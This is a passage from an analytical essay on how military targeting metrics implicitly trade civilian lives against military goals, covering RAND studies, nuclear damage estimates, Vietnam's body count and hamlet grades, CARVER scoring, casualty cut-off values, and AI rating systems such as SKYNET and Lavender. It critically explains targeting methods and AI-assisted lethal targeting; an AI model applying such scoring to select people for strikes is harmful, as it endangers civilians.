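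Two other assumptions probably mattered at least as much. Staff at the Air University, the Air Force's center for military education, objected that Paxson had assumed small budgets, and argued that jets would be more efficient with more money. They also objected to his assumption of a single strike. If there is no second mission, the calculation gives no value to a bomber that comes home or to the ability to bring it home. This undervalues crews less visibly than leaving them out of a formula, because the assumption looks like a description of the war rather than a judgment about what matters.

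The Air Force rejected the recommendation. It had ordered its first jet bombers in 1948, so concern for crews was not its only reason. Watts thinks the Air Force was right, partly because the B-52, a jet that entered service in 1955, is still flying. The B-52's long service shows that jets stayed useful for many purposes, but it can't show which aircraft would have done best in the strike Paxson modeled, since that strike never happened.

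RAND quickly produced a narrower study that allowed for repeated strikes. Edward Barlow, who led RAND's next large project, on air defense, acknowledged that factors analysts cannot yet quantify "tend to be omitted from serious consideration".

### The criterion problem

RAND's economists thought the difficulty was more general than one bad study. The criterion problem, as they called it, was how to choose a test for the best option when the benefits and costs have no common unit. Jack Hirshleifer raised it in a 1950 memorandum. He wrote that replacing a trained man might cost $10,000, but the Air Force might prefer to lose $15,000 of equipment to save him. There must be some limit to what it would give up, he argued, and, "cold-blooded as it may sound", planners should value losses of men at that limit.

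Hirshleifer, Charles Hitch and four colleagues developed the point at RAND in a 1951 paper, *What Is the Best System?*, which Watts believes is the earliest formulation of the criterion problem. They proposed that analysts work out the efficient combinations of money and lives, meaning those in which saving more bomber crews would require spending more. The Air Force or the Joint Chiefs of Staff would then pick one. They observed that any such choice implies a definite exchange ratio between lives and dollars, which is the reasoning behind an implied weight.

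The 1951 paper recommended that military leaders reveal the ratio to designers early if they could, because a set of efficient combinations leaves most of the choice open. Hitch and McKean (1960), in *The Economics of Defense in the Nuclear Age*, were more doubtful, although Hitch had also co-written the 1951 paper. As Banzhaf recounts, they considered values for life based on past decisions, court awards, lost income and the cost of saving lives, and found that none was valid in general. They preferred to show decision-makers the combinations and let them choose.

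Their approach shows the tradeoff, but it suits a choice among a few bomber fleets better than a daily list of several hundred buildings. Sorting the buildings into a single ordered list requires a ratio or a fixed limit on harm.

Dividing the benefit by the cost does not avoid the problem. An example Roland McKean published in 1964 compares a bombing system that destroys 10 targets for $1 billion with one that destroys 200 for $50 billion. The ratio favors the first system, which destroys ten targets per billion dollars, while the second destroys four. But a country that needs to destroy 200 targets can't do it with the first system, which, McKean warned, might "merely invite and lose a war inexpensively". Paxson's three criteria were all ratios of this kind.

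Watts defends the RAND analysts by pointing out that their task was harder than that of the wartime analysts. A navy could try larger convoys and see what happened, but the Air Force would have to keep a new bomber for ten or fifteen years, and there was no nuclear war under way in which to test the analysis.

### Blast without fire

From the early 1950s, American nuclear planners predicted damage with a system of vulnerability numbers, which estimated how targets would withstand a bomb's blast but ignored the fires the bomb would start. *Whole World on Fire* (Eden, 2004) argues that organizations which concentrate on what they do well can build a poor picture of the world that reinforces itself. *It Is Certain There Will be Many Firestorms* (Burr, 2004) summarizes the book and publishes declassified documents on the dispute over fire damage. The focus on blast began with the bombing campaigns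 of the Second World War. Later, in nuclear tests, staff made buildings fire-resistant so that they could measure blast more accurately. The tests therefore produced good data on blast but little on fire, which made blast seem like the only predictable effect.

The omission increases the number of weapons a plan calls for. Suppose planners must destroy 100 square miles, and one bomb destroys 25 by blast alone or 50 by blast and fire together. (These figures are invented, but Eden considers it very conservative to assume that fire doubles the damage.) Planners who count only blast will assign four bombs when two would be enough. If they use the same method to predict the harm from four bombs, they will expect 100 square miles of destruction and cause up to 200.

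Senior officials noticed this in 1960, when the first unified American nuclear war plan was nearly complete. In November a general wrote on behalf of Thomas Gates, the Secretary of Defense, that counting only blast had perhaps raised weapons requirements "unrealistically". George Kistiakowsky, President Eisenhower's science adviser, reported that the plan neglected fire and fallout and objected to "unnecessary and undesirable overkill". Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, agreed about fire. He also wrote that the plan's standard for adequate damage was so high that facilities in Hiroshima that were unusable and never repaired would not have met it.

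The planners answered in a staff study in June 1961. They wrote that firestorms "may or may not occur" and cited Nagasaki as a city that had not had one, which Eden disputes. In 1983 the physicists Harold Brode and Richard Small argued that planners could predict fire damage about as reliably as blast damage, and Brode's group spent the decade working out how. The new method came close to adoption, but in the early 1990s the vice admiral who was deputy director of the planning staff canceled the research. He called fire "gravy", saying that it made everything worse and that there was no need to measure it.

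There is a reasonable argument for the planners' position. Someone who must be sure of destroying a target may want to count only the effects that are certain to occur. That is cautious about military success but incautious about civilians, because the uncertain effects will kill people if they occur. A planner who wants to be careful about both needs two separate estimates of damage, a low one for judging military success and a high one for judging civilian harm.

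The physicist Peter Zimmerman attacked Eden's *Whole World on Fire* in a *Physics Today* review, arguing that Eden and her collaborator Theodore Postol had mistaken a well-known fact for a discovery and had only conspiracy to explain their claim that planners deliberately ignored fire. Brode (2005), in *Book Review on Fire*, replied that he had been so much a part of the process that he would probably have noticed a conspiracy, and called Eden's findings arguable but "difficult to refute". Zimmerman (2005), in the same exchange, apologized for misstating the size and height of the explosions Eden compares, but maintained that her comparison was unfair because the two bombs did not burst at equivalent heights.

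The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) lists the link between blast and the fires that follow in collapsed areas as a key source of uncertainty. This supports the planners' claim that fire is hard to predict, but uncertainty about an effect is a poor reason to treat it as zero. Researchers at Johns Hopkins APL, a laboratory that works for the US military, note that traditional military assessments omit fire and that fuller ones might support smaller arsenals.

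The documents leave little doubt that senior officials knew about the omission and that the planners defended it. It is much harder to say how many weapons a different measure would have saved. The damage standard that Burke criticized would have kept the number of weapons high even if planners had counted fire, and a staff that learned its bombs were twice as destructive as it had assumed might have added targets instead of giving up bombs.

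### The body count

In Vietnam the United States fought a war without a front line, so commanders could not judge progress by ground gained and needed another way to compare one month or province with another. American and South Vietnamese leaders met in Honolulu in February 1966, and the goals for the year included inflicting losses on the enemy as fast as it could field new men. The number of enemy dead was an obvious measure of progress toward that goal.

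The body count was a poor measure of progress toward winning in Vietnam. Alain Enthoven, who ran the Pentagon's systems analysis office, explained one reason in a May 1967 memorandum to Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense. The enemy started most of the fighting and could therefore control its own losses. If they rose too high, it could avoid battle until it had recovered, however many troops the United States sent.

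The count also affected what units did and reported. Superiors compared units by their totals, and a high total could help an officer's career. Soldiers often could not tell a dead guerrilla from a dead farmer, and they had a reason to report both as enemy. For *The War Managers* (1977), Douglas Kinnard, a retired general, surveyed Army generals who had served in the war, and 61 percent said the count was often inflated.

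During Operation Speedy Express, between December 1968 and May 1969, the Army's 9th Infantry Division reported killing 10,899 enemy fighters in the Mekong Delta and captured 748 weapons. An internal Army inquiry later estimated that the operation may have caused 5,000 to 7,000 civilian casualties. The low weapons count alone does not prove that the dead were civilians, because troops can't recover every weapon after a night ambush or an air attack.

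The body count failed in two ways. Some units reported farmers as guerrillas, and even an accurate count measured progress toward the wrong objective when the enemy could replace the guerrillas it lost. Stricter counting rules could have fixed only the first problem. General Creighton Abrams, who took command in 1968, put more emphasis on protecting the population, yet Speedy Express took place under him. Gregory Daddis argues in *No Sure Victory* (2011) that the body count was part of a larger problem in the Army, which collected enormous amounts of data without settling which of them showed progress toward its strategic goals.

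### The Hamlet Evaluation System

The Hamlet Evaluation System, which began reporting in January 1967, was an attempt to measure control of the countryside instead of deaths. Each month American advisers graded the hamlets in their districts from A to E on 18 indicators. Nine covered security, such as guerrilla activity, and nine covered development, such as schools and health care. A hamlet's overall grade was the average of the 18. Officials counted hamlets graded A, B or C as relatively secure and those graded D or E as contested. They put hamlets under enemy control in a separate category.

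Because the grade was an average, better schooling could offset more guerrilla activity. A family deciding whether it was safe to sleep at home would hardly have accepted that tradeoff, nor would an officer planning a patrol.

Late in 1967, officials publicly cited the system's finding that about two-thirds of South Vietnam's people lived in relatively secure areas. The Tet Offensive, a wave of attacks on towns and cities across the country, began a few weeks later. To the system's credit, it registered the damage, and the secure share fell. The size of the task also counts in its favor, since South Vietnam had more than 10,000 hamlets and nobody in Saigon could have compared them from personal knowledge.

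An adviser who graded a hamlet was also helping to improve it, so a low grade could reflect badly on the adviser's own work. In November 1968 the allies began a three-month campaign to raise about 1,000 contested hamlets to at least a C. Raising a hamlet from D to C counted toward this goal but raising one from C to A did not, so officials had good reason to choose hamlets that were already close to a C and to judge them generously. Ben Connable argues in *Embracing the Fog of War* (2012) that centralized systems of this kind are more basically flawed because they remove the local context needed to interpret the numbers.

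A 1970 revision addressed the advisers' temptation to grade generously. Advisers now answered detailed questions instead of choosing the grades themselves, and a computer combined the answers using weights the advisers did not know. This made it harder to steer a hamlet toward a C, but it also kept the people who knew the hamlet best from easily seeing when the formula had weighed something badly.

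Archives can rarely show what would have happened if officials had measured something else, but the revised system makes it possible to estimate some effects of the grades themselves. American planners used its scores to help choose where to send air strikes. The computer calculated a precise score for each hamlet and then rounded it to a whole grade, so two hamlets with almost identical scores could get different grades. Melissa Dell and Pablo Querubín, in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (2018), compared hamlets on either side of these cutoffs. Those rounded down were more likely to be bombed, and the bombing made them less secure by increasing insurgent activity and weakening local government.

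## Published scoring rules for choosing targets

The advisers who supplied answers for the revised Hamlet Evaluation System were not shown its weights. Some scoring rules for choosing targets are public, so anyone can check which considerations are scored separately, who set the weights, and whether the people who use the scores can see those weights.

### CARVER

CARVER is a scoring method that US special operations forces use to choose among targets, or among the parts of one target. The U.S. Army's *Target Analysis Process*, an appendix to the manual FM 34-36, tells intelligence officers to score each candidate from 1 to 10 on six factors and add up the scores. The table applies the method to two imaginary military sites, a command post in a town (site J) and a radar station in open country (site K).

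| Factor | Meaning of a high score | Site J | Site K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criticality | Its loss would quickly stop something the enemy needs | 9 | 6 |
| Accessibility | A team can reach it easily | 6 | 7 |
| Recuperability | Repair would take a long time | 8 | 6 |
| Vulnerability | The team has the means to damage it | 7 | 7 |
| Effect | The wider consequences are good on balance | 2 | 6 |
| Recognizability | A team can identify it easily | 8 | 7 |
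| Total | | 40 | 39 |

The manual's rule is to attack the targets with the highest totals first, so site J comes first. But its effect score of 2 is in the manual's lowest band, for "overwhelmingly negative effects" with no significant positive ones.

This can happen because, when scores are added, points gained on one factor can offset points lost on another. Under CARVER, an attack with moderately negative wider effects scores two points less than one with neutral effects, and a target that would take up to a month to repair scores two points more than one that would take up to a week. The longer repair time therefore exactly offsets the worse effects. The manual gives no weights, so all six factors count equally. Three of them (accessibility, vulnerability and recognizability) concern how easy the attack would be, so ease makes up half of the possible total.

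Adding the scores can mislead even an officer who cares only about military results. A site that nobody can reach would score 51 if it got a 1 for accessibility and a 10 for each of the other five factors. It would rank above a site with six 8s, which totals 48, even though an attack on the unreachable site would almost certainly fail.

Civilian harm falls under effect rather than having its own column. Effect covers all significant consequences, "whether desired or not", from military to psychological. According to the manual, this factor traditionally dealt with the local population but now has a broader scope. Deaths among residents can therefore be obscured twice, first when an officer weighs them against military gains to give a single effect score, and again when that score goes into the total.

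In CARVER's favor, the user sees the whole matrix, so anyone who reads down the column for site J will find the 2 and can ask about it. The manual also calls for the intelligence officer to discuss each option's strengths and weaknesses with the planners, and the legal checks on a target still apply. A minimum score for effect would remove site J before the scores were added, but the manual sets no such minimum. It states that after this process the officer "can comfortably defend his choices".

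### The high-payoff target list

The Army's general targeting doctrine, in FM 3-60, relies on a commander's stated priorities instead of a sum. The staff begin with target value analysis, identifying the assets the enemy commander most needs for the operation, called high-value targets, and comparing their value. From these, they pick the high-payoff targets, whose loss would most help their own side's plan. The commander approves a list that ranks the high-payoff targets for each phase of the operation. Air defenses might come first while aircraft need a way in, and artillery might come first once ground troops advance.

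The commander's priorities are explicit, they come from the person responsible for the operation, and everyone who works from the list can see them. But the list gives only their order, not how much more one target type matters than another. If it puts air defenses above artillery, an officer who followed it literally would attack a minor radar before the enemy's best battery. If the staff enter the commander's guidance into an automated system as default values, someone has to turn the order into numbers and choose gaps that the commander never specified.

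Civilian harm does not affect the order here either. The list mostly names types of target, so a radar in a field and a radar beside a school can fall under the same entry. The staff consider civilian harm separately, through lists of places that nobody may strike, restrictions on particular targets and legal review. Like the hard constraints described earlier, these can rule out the radar beside the school but cannot rank it lower.

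### The casualty cut-off value

The non-combatant casualty cut-off value is a set number of expected civilian deaths. An officer who wants to carry out a strike likely to exceed it must ask a higher authority for approval. In the American campaign against Islamic State, that authority could be the commander of the air operations center, the regional commander, the Secretary of Defense or the president, as Defense Daily reported in June 2021.

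The expected number of deaths comes from a process called collateral damage estimation. Planners examine how different weapons would affect the target's surroundings and recommend ways to reduce the harm. Analysts study the daily movements of civilians nearby, and software helps with the calculations. The staff then compare the estimate with the cut-off value.

The values have varied widely between American campaigns:

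| Campaign | Cut-off value |
|---|---|
| Iraq, 2003 | 30 |
| Afghanistan, 2009 | 1 |
| Iraq and Syria, until late 2016 | 0 for most targets |

The Afghan figure comes from a 2017 article by Major R. Scott Adams in the *Harvard National Security Journal*, and the other two come from Defense Daily. Values also depended on the target. Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force officer and former deputy commander in the campaign against Islamic State, said Osama bin Laden's value would have been 30 and a low-level commander's was typically zero.

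The Pentagon says it stopped using cut-off values in 2018 because it found them neither effective nor useful. In 2022 it adopted a strategy that called for more detailed planning, including real-time mapping of where civilians are. According to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026), the Trump administration ended that program in 2025. Current and former officials told Allam that the administration had also lowered the level of authority needed to use lethal force and broadened the categories of targets. The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, wrote that civilian protection work still had reduced staff and funding at the end of the 2025 fiscal year and that a decision on its scope was pending. In August 2026, *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (Rose and Allam, 2026) reported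 that a partial restoration was possible. Rules of engagement are normally secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether any current American operation has a numerical limit.

A cut-off value is only as good as the estimates that staff compare with it. Marc Garlasco, who worked on targeting for the 2003 invasion of Iraq and later investigated air strikes for the United Nations, told Defense Daily that the military never checked expected deaths against actual ones. He said his team relied on old census figures in 2003. The Pentagon replied that it was generally not practical to isolate how well a particular estimation tool worked. Larry Lewis, who had studied civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, strongly disagreed and said that researchers had observed differences between predicted and actual harm.

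An American strike in Mosul in March 2017 shows how large the error can be. The target was two snipers on the second floor of a building. The bomb also set off explosives that Islamic State had planted, according to the Pentagon, and more than 100 civilians died. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance of the building for two days. The general who approved the strike did not know that civilians were inside, and the investigating officer concluded that the general would have refused if he had known. The data were at fault, and a stricter cut-off would not have prevented the deaths unless somebody had first found the civilians.

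### Number or judgment

In *Proportionality under Pressure*, the law professor Jessica Dorsey (2025) objects to the cut-off value even when the estimate is right. She argues that proportionality depends on context and requires a fresh judgment for every attack, whereas a cut-off value sets a fixed benchmark in advance. Staff can then approve a strike below the number without further steps to ensure that it is legal, and the commander's judgment may become a formality. She expects AI decision-support systems to make this worse because they produce more estimates, faster, and present them as optimized solutions. A commander could also anchor on an early estimate and fail to move away from it when new information arrives. Dorsey mentions reports that Israel used such values in Gaza.

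Defenders of the cut-off value reply that it only determines who may approve a strike. An officer whose strike falls below the cut-off still has to decide whether the harm would be excessive. Five expected deaths could be far too many to kill one ordinary soldier, even if the cut-off is ten. A strike above the cut-off may still be lawful. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, complained that a value of zero "far exceeds the standards of international law".

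Whether the number implies a weight depends on which reading is correct. If officers treated 30 as permission to kill up to 30 civilians to destroy a target, they would be acting as if destroying it were worth at least 30 lives. If 30 only determines who decides, it implies no exchange rate between targets and lives, though it does imply that a junior officer can be trusted with decisions involving up to that many deaths.

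The history gives some support to both sides. Gersten traced the practice to the first night of the war in Afghanistan in 2001, when a military lawyer stopped a strike on the Taliban leader Mullah Omar because four unidentified people were around him. Gersten was sure they were bodyguards. Months later, he said, the regional command held a conference to agree on numbers in advance, so that lawyers "could be told to stand down" and the commander could make the proportionality judgment. By his account, agreeing on numbers protected the commander's authority to judge, as the defenders say, but it did so by cutting short arguments like the one over the four people, which is close to what Dorsey fears.

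Some people who work to protect civilians still wanted to keep the numbers. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch said that without a cut-off value or something like it, nothing forces the military to discuss how many civilian casualties are acceptable. Chris Woods, the director of the monitoring group Airwars, saw strong evidence that lower values led to less civilian harm. The effect of lower values is hard to separate from everything else that changes when commanders become more cautious, but his concern about having no check at all is reasonable.

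A cut-off value seems easier to defend as a trigger for extra review than as a test of proportionality. Even as a trigger, it may distort planning, much as the C grade did for hamlets in Vietnam. If the cut-off is ten, planners have a strong incentive to reduce an estimate of eleven to ten, perhaps by using a smaller bomb, but no comparable incentive to reduce an estimate of ten to two.

### From written to learned weights

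In the rules described so far, people wrote down the weights or the order. In *Threat assessment model in air defense systems using Artificial Neural Networks*, Taşdemir and Atan (2026) instead trained a neural network to score approaching aircraft by threat, so that air defenses can deal with the most dangerous first. The network combines 26 criteria, including speed, altitude and distance, into one score.

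The researchers first weighted each criterion by how often it appeared in 56 earlier studies. Distance to the air defense system accounted for 49 of the 368 appearances, so its weight is 49/368, or 0.133. The aircraft's intent appeared eight times and has a weight of 0.022. Distance therefore counts about six times as much as intent. But the earlier studies may have used distance more often because radar measures it easily, while intent is hard to observe.

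They then collected data on 223 targets from the earlier studies. A full table would have had 5,798 entries, but they found only 1,552 and estimated the other 73 percent. With the table complete, they calculated a weighted sum W for each target and combined it with the threat score S that the original study had given:

T = √(S × W).

If S is 0.36 and W is 0.64, for example, T is 0.48. T is the label that the network learned to predict.

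The network's predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with T on the 20% of targets held back for testing. This was the best of four set-ups, and the others ranged from 0.89 to 0.95. The correlation measures agreement with a composite score that Taşdemir and Atan designed themselves, though they describe it as high accuracy in predicting threat levels. W is a weighted sum of the same 26 criteria that the network receives, so a spreadsheet could calculate that part of T exactly. S comes from other researchers' scoring methods, and neither S nor W records what any aircraft went on to do. If Taşdemir and Atan had given intent ten times as much weight and retrained the network, it might have reached a similar correlation while ranking the aircraft in a different order.

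The way they filled in missing values may have raised the correlation further. They write that they took values from targets with similar threat scores. If so, the estimated inputs already contain information about the threat score. In their demonstration with five aircraft, the distance to the air defense system has the largest weight, but it was missing for all five and had to be estimated.

The single score reflects several value judgments. The two criteria that bear most directly on whether an aircraft might be civilian, its response to a friend-or-foe signal and its flight plan, together have about half the weight of distance. No criterion covers the number of people on the ground who could be hit by wreckage. Missing information raises an aircraft's score, because the researchers did not want the defenders to overlook a target they knew little about. This makes sense for deciding where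 to look next but much less sense for deciding what to shoot at, since little would also be known about an airliner with a broken transponder. The weight on uncertainty is only 0.022, but Taşdemir and Atan suggest that the scores could set priorities for automatic engagement.

They also asked 38 experts to rank 20 types of target, found large disagreements, and averaged the rankings. They consider it an advantage that the model offers an average view and reduces variation between people. But some of that variation may reflect different judgments about what most needs defending, and an operator who sees only a score of 0.73 cannot tell that the experts disagreed.

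The weights are also harder to inspect than in CARVER. The written weights went into the label, but the trained network spreads their influence over many internal connections, and Taşdemir and Atan acknowledge that the network's "black-box nature" is a weakness. In a Modern War Institute article, Crifasi describes a study of AI targeting methods that rejected two other kinds of model because their outputs could not be explained. He calls this a legal obstacle as well as a technical one, because commanders must answer for the necessity and proportionality of an attack. He also says that advanced neural networks need very large labeled data sets, which armies in the field often lack.

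### A column for proportionality

*Fuzzy AHP Model for Courses of Action Comparison in Military Operations*, by Maathuis and Ambtman, presents a model for comparing whole plans, or courses of action, that includes civilian harm in its formula. It uses six criteria: simplicity, maneuver, security, surprise, stealth and proportionality, which is the one that covers civilian harm. Experts compare the criteria two at a time and say in words how much more important one is than the other. The software turns each answer into a "fuzzy" number, a range with a most plausible value in the middle, and averages the experts' answers to get the weights. It then multiplies each plan's scores by the weights and adds them up.

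The model's test case was an imaginary operation to stop a drone attack on a president. The options were to shut down the capital's power grid, interfere with the drone's controls or jam its signals. Three experts, in cyber operations, military operations and military law, supplied the comparisons, and interfering with the controls received the highest total.

Here named people set the weights for a particular operation and others can read their answers, which is an improvement on counting how often a criterion appears in old papers. The experts also decide how much the proportionality score matters, but a separate machine learning model calculates it, and Maathuis and Ambtman leave that model outside the scope of their paper. The user can therefore see the weight on civilian harm but not how the software calculated the amount.

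Scoring proportionality as one criterion among several also lets high scores on the others offset a poor score on it. Shutting down the power grid could harm hospitals and homes across a city, yet the plan could still rank well if it scored high enough on surprise and stealth. The law doesn't allow that tradeoff. Averaging the experts' weights makes this worse, because two experts who give proportionality little weight can outweigh a lawyer who gives it a lot. It would fit the law better to have a commander and a lawyer reject any disproportionate plan first, and then to use the model to compare the rest, with civilian harm still among the criteria.

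### Rules on paper and in use

A published rule shows what an organization told its staff to count, but not how they used the result. The manual doesn't show whether special operations teams routinely overruled CARVER totals or relied on them alone. The two newer models are further from practice. Taşdemir and Atan used simulated data and data from the literature, and say they have not fully tested the network in real-time combat conditions. Maathuis and Ambtman tried their model on a single invented case.

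The cut-off value is the only rule here whose routine use a senior user has described. A strike above the limit formally needed a higher officer's consent, but in Gersten's account that officer left the decision to him. Gersten recalled waking General Lloyd Austin, then the regional commander, in the middle of the night to ask for a value of 15. He said Austin told him "100 times out of 100" to do what he thought best.

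## Scored lists of people in leaked documents and testimony

Armed forces and intelligence agencies rarely publish how they score people. Outsiders know about some of their lists only because Edward Snowden leaked American documents and Israeli officers talked to journalists. The leaked slides on one American program contain exact error rates but almost nothing about how anyone used the scores. The Israeli officers gave few measurements when they described, in detail, how they used their own scores.

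### SKYNET

In June 2012 staff at the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, presented slides on a program for finding al-Qaeda couriers among phone users in Pakistan. The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) reproduces the slides. The program scored about 55 million phone identities by how closely their owners' phone habits and travel resembled those of known couriers. It did not trace calls to or from the couriers. The Intercept also published companion slides that list some of the habits, such as taking only incoming calls and often swapping SIM cards or handsets or switching the phone off.

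The analysts had only seven known couriers. For each one, they trained the program to tell the other six from a random sample of Pakistani phones, then checked how the one left out scored. They assumed that nobody in the random sample was a courier. When the threshold was set to catch half of the couriers, 0.18 percent of the other phones also scored above it. The analysts then added phone numbers from intelligence reports containing the word "courier". The false-alarm rate fell to 0.008 percent, but the program still missed half of the couriers.

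These rates are low, but there were 55 million phones. The table shows what would follow if Pakistan had 100 or 1,000 couriers (both numbers are invented):

| | First version | With the added numbers |
|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate | 0.18% | 0.008% |
| Innocent people above the threshold | 99,000 | 4,400 |
| Share above the threshold who are couriers, if there are 100 | 0.05% | 1.1% |
| Share above the threshold who are couriers, if there are 1,000 | 0.5% | 10% |

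Even in the most favorable case, nine in ten people above the threshold would be innocent. Attacking all of them would be worthwhile only if the good of killing one courier at least equaled the harm of killing about nine innocent people.

The analysts looked at the top of the ranking, and nothing in the slides suggests that they wanted to act on everyone above the threshold. The NSA was already monitoring 21 of the 500 highest-scoring phones. A random selection of 500 would have included fewer than one on average, so the analysts believed their approach was promising. The comparison shows that the program's scores matched the agency's earlier suspicions more often than chance would, but those suspicions could have been wrong, since a monitored phone does not necessarily belong to a courier.

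Among the phones that had traveled to Peshawar and Lahore, the one with the highest score probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. The Intercept reported that he had interviewed Osama bin Laden, and a journalist who visits militant leaders may well travel like a courier. If so, the score could have accurately measured how much his travel resembled a courier's, and the objective was at fault because people can travel like couriers without being couriers. The slide also labels Zaidan a member of al-Qaeda, which he denied. If he was telling the truth, the agency's records were also wrong.

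No strike is known to have been based on a SKYNET score. The slides describe the results as preliminary and do not mention strikes. In 2018 an American judge dismissed a lawsuit by Zaidan, finding that only speculation connected SKYNET with a kill list. SPYSCAPE's *SKYNET* reports that the NSA did not answer when asked whether it still used the program.

### A priority list in Afghanistan

NATO forces in Afghanistan kept a Joint Prioritized Effects List of people to kill, capture or watch. In August 2010 it contained 669 targets at four levels of priority, according to the secret documents behind Der Spiegel's *Obama's Lists* (2014). It included drug dealers as well as insurgents. There is no public evidence that software or a formula set the priority levels.

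The priority levels did not fully determine who was attacked first. Locating a mobile phone was sometimes enough to start an operation, so a minor figure with a traceable phone could be easier to attack than an important one who had stopped using his. In February 2011 the crew of a British helicopter targeted a mid-ranking Taliban commander listed at the third of the four priority levels. The gunner lost sight of him and hit a man and his son instead, killing the boy.

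An officer familiar with the list told Der Spiegel that, as a rule of thumb, NATO's commander in Kabul decided whether to accept a risk to up to ten civilians. Like the American casualty cut-off value, this rule determined who made the decision but did not change anyone's rank on the list. Der Spiegel also reported that General David Petraeus, the commander in 2010, told diplomats his forces had "neutralized" at least 365 insurgent commanders in three months. Like the Vietnam body count, that figure does not show how quickly the insurgents replaced the men they lost.

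### How Lavender rated people

Most public knowledge of Lavender, the Israeli system that rates people, comes from *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call. Six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting during the war in Gaza spoke to Abraham anonymously.

By their account, Lavender drew on surveillance data about most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. Its developers gave it examples of known members of the military wings of Hamas, which governed Gaza, and of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. The software learned what these people had in common and rated other residents from 1 to 100 by how likely they were to be militants. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's main signals intelligence unit, gives examples of what might raise a rating in such a system, including being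 in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones every few months.

One source who had worked with the developers said they used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included employees of the Hamas-run internal security ministry and civil defense workers among the training examples. If the records were accurate about where these people worked, the objective was at fault, because the developers had counted people who were not fighting as militants. A model trained on emergency workers' phone habits will also tend to rate other people with similar habits highly.

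About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of the people Lavender had marked and found that about 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then approved general use of the system. The staff judged affiliation by the army's own standard. If that standard was too broad, they might have counted a civil defense worker as correctly marked, and the share of people wrongly marked would be higher than 10 percent.

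One officer said the system marked 37,000 people at its peak. If 10 percent of them were errors, Lavender wrongly marked 3,700 people, or about 0.16 percent of the residents who were not militants. That is close to the false-alarm rate of SKYNET's first version, but nearly everyone SKYNET flagged would have been a false alarm. The results differ mainly because militants made up more than 1 percent of Gaza's population on these figures, while al-Qaeda couriers were extremely rare in Pakistan.

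### The shifting threshold

The officers said the rating that made someone a target varied. One said the numbers changed constantly with the definition of a Hamas operative, and that a broader definition brought in police officers and civil defense staff. He said that on days when too few people had a high enough rating, his team attacked at a lower threshold while superiors shouted at them for more targets.

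The effect of a quota described earlier also appeared in a real war. The notional brigade had more candidates than aircraft, whereas the Israeli air force could strike faster than intelligence staff could supply approved targets. *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026) recounts a cabinet exchange that an Israeli newspaper published. About 48 hours into the war, the chief of staff reported 1,500 targets struck, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked, "Why not 5,000 targets?" The chief of staff answered that the army did not have that many approved. By the 35th day, the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets, an average of more than 400 a day.

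Those 15,000 targets include buildings and other sites, and nobody has published how many of them came from Lavender. But the exchange supports the officers' claim that people at the top wanted more targets than the existing process could provide. Ben Daniel argues that AI supplied the means for killing that political leaders already intended. On that view, a better rating system would have done little to limit the killing, because the pressure to strike came from outside the system.

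The threshold also affected the reviewers' workload. One officer said he usually spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, since the armed groups had no women in their military wings. At that speed, reviewing 37,000 people would take about 206 hours, which ten officers could finish in three working days. At ten minutes each, it would take more than 6,000 hours. Checking the target's sex could reveal that a militant had given his phone to his wife, but not that he had given it to his brother.

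One source defended the quick checks by saying that a junior militant was not worth much staff time. That may be a sensible way to ration analysts' time if the only risk is that a junior militant escapes, but it leaves out the harm to a man the software marked by mistake and to everyone who lives with him.

### What the rating did not decide

Several other decisions lay between a high rating and a bomb. The table lists the main ones as the officers described them to Abraham.

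| Question | How the army settled it |
|---|---|
| How likely is this man to be a militant? | Lavender's rating |
| How high a rating is enough? | Officers set a threshold and changed it |
| May the army bomb a junior militant at home? | Commanders allowed it after October 7, 2023 |
| Is he at home? | Software called "Where's Daddy?" sent an alert |
| How many civilians are in the house? | Software estimated it |
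| How many civilian deaths are acceptable? | Commanders set an allowance by the target's rank |
| Which bomb? | Officers saved guided bombs for more important targets |

Only the first row concerns the ranker itself. Abraham reports that before the war the army used the term "human target" for senior commanders, whom it might bomb at home with civilians present. After the Hamas attack of October 7, it extended the category to every member of the military wings. Membership was now enough to make someone a target, so a rating for likely membership became much more useful.

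"Where's Daddy?" tracked thousands of the marked people and notified the army when one of them entered his family's home. Officers said homes were the easiest place to find them. Striking there gave up civilian safety for certainty about the target's location, since a man is easiest to locate at night, when he and his family are asleep at home. Even so, hours could pass between the alert and the strike, and some bombs killed a family after the target had left. A more accurate Lavender would not have changed the choice to strike homes or the delay.

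The Gospel, the Israeli system that proposes buildings as targets, reportedly has the advantage of speed. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in 2023 that the army used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza and that a new system had produced 100 in a day, half of which the army attacked. The Israeli military said in a November 2023 statement that the Gospel gives recommendations to a human analyst. There is much less testimony about how it scores buildings than about how Lavender rates people, and nothing public shows whether the score takes residents into account.

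### Casualty allowances

The officers told Abraham that in the first weeks of the war the army permitted the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on a junior militant, where it had previously permitted none. For a senior commander, it approved more than 100 civilian deaths on several occasions. The limit for junior militants went up and down, and one source told the Guardian that it was at one point as low as five.

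These figures allow an estimate of the implied weight. Suppose 90 percent of the targets are militants, the target is at home, and killing a wrongly identified man is as bad as killing any other civilian. A strike expected to kill 20 bystanders then kills 0.9 militants and 20.1 civilians on average. It is worth making only if killing one junior militant is worth at least 20.1/0.9, or about 22, civilian lives.

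| Bystanders expected to die | Civilian lives that one militant's death must be worth | The same, if every target were a militant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 5 | 5.7 | 5 |
| 15 | 16.8 | 15 |
| 20 | 22.3 | 20 |

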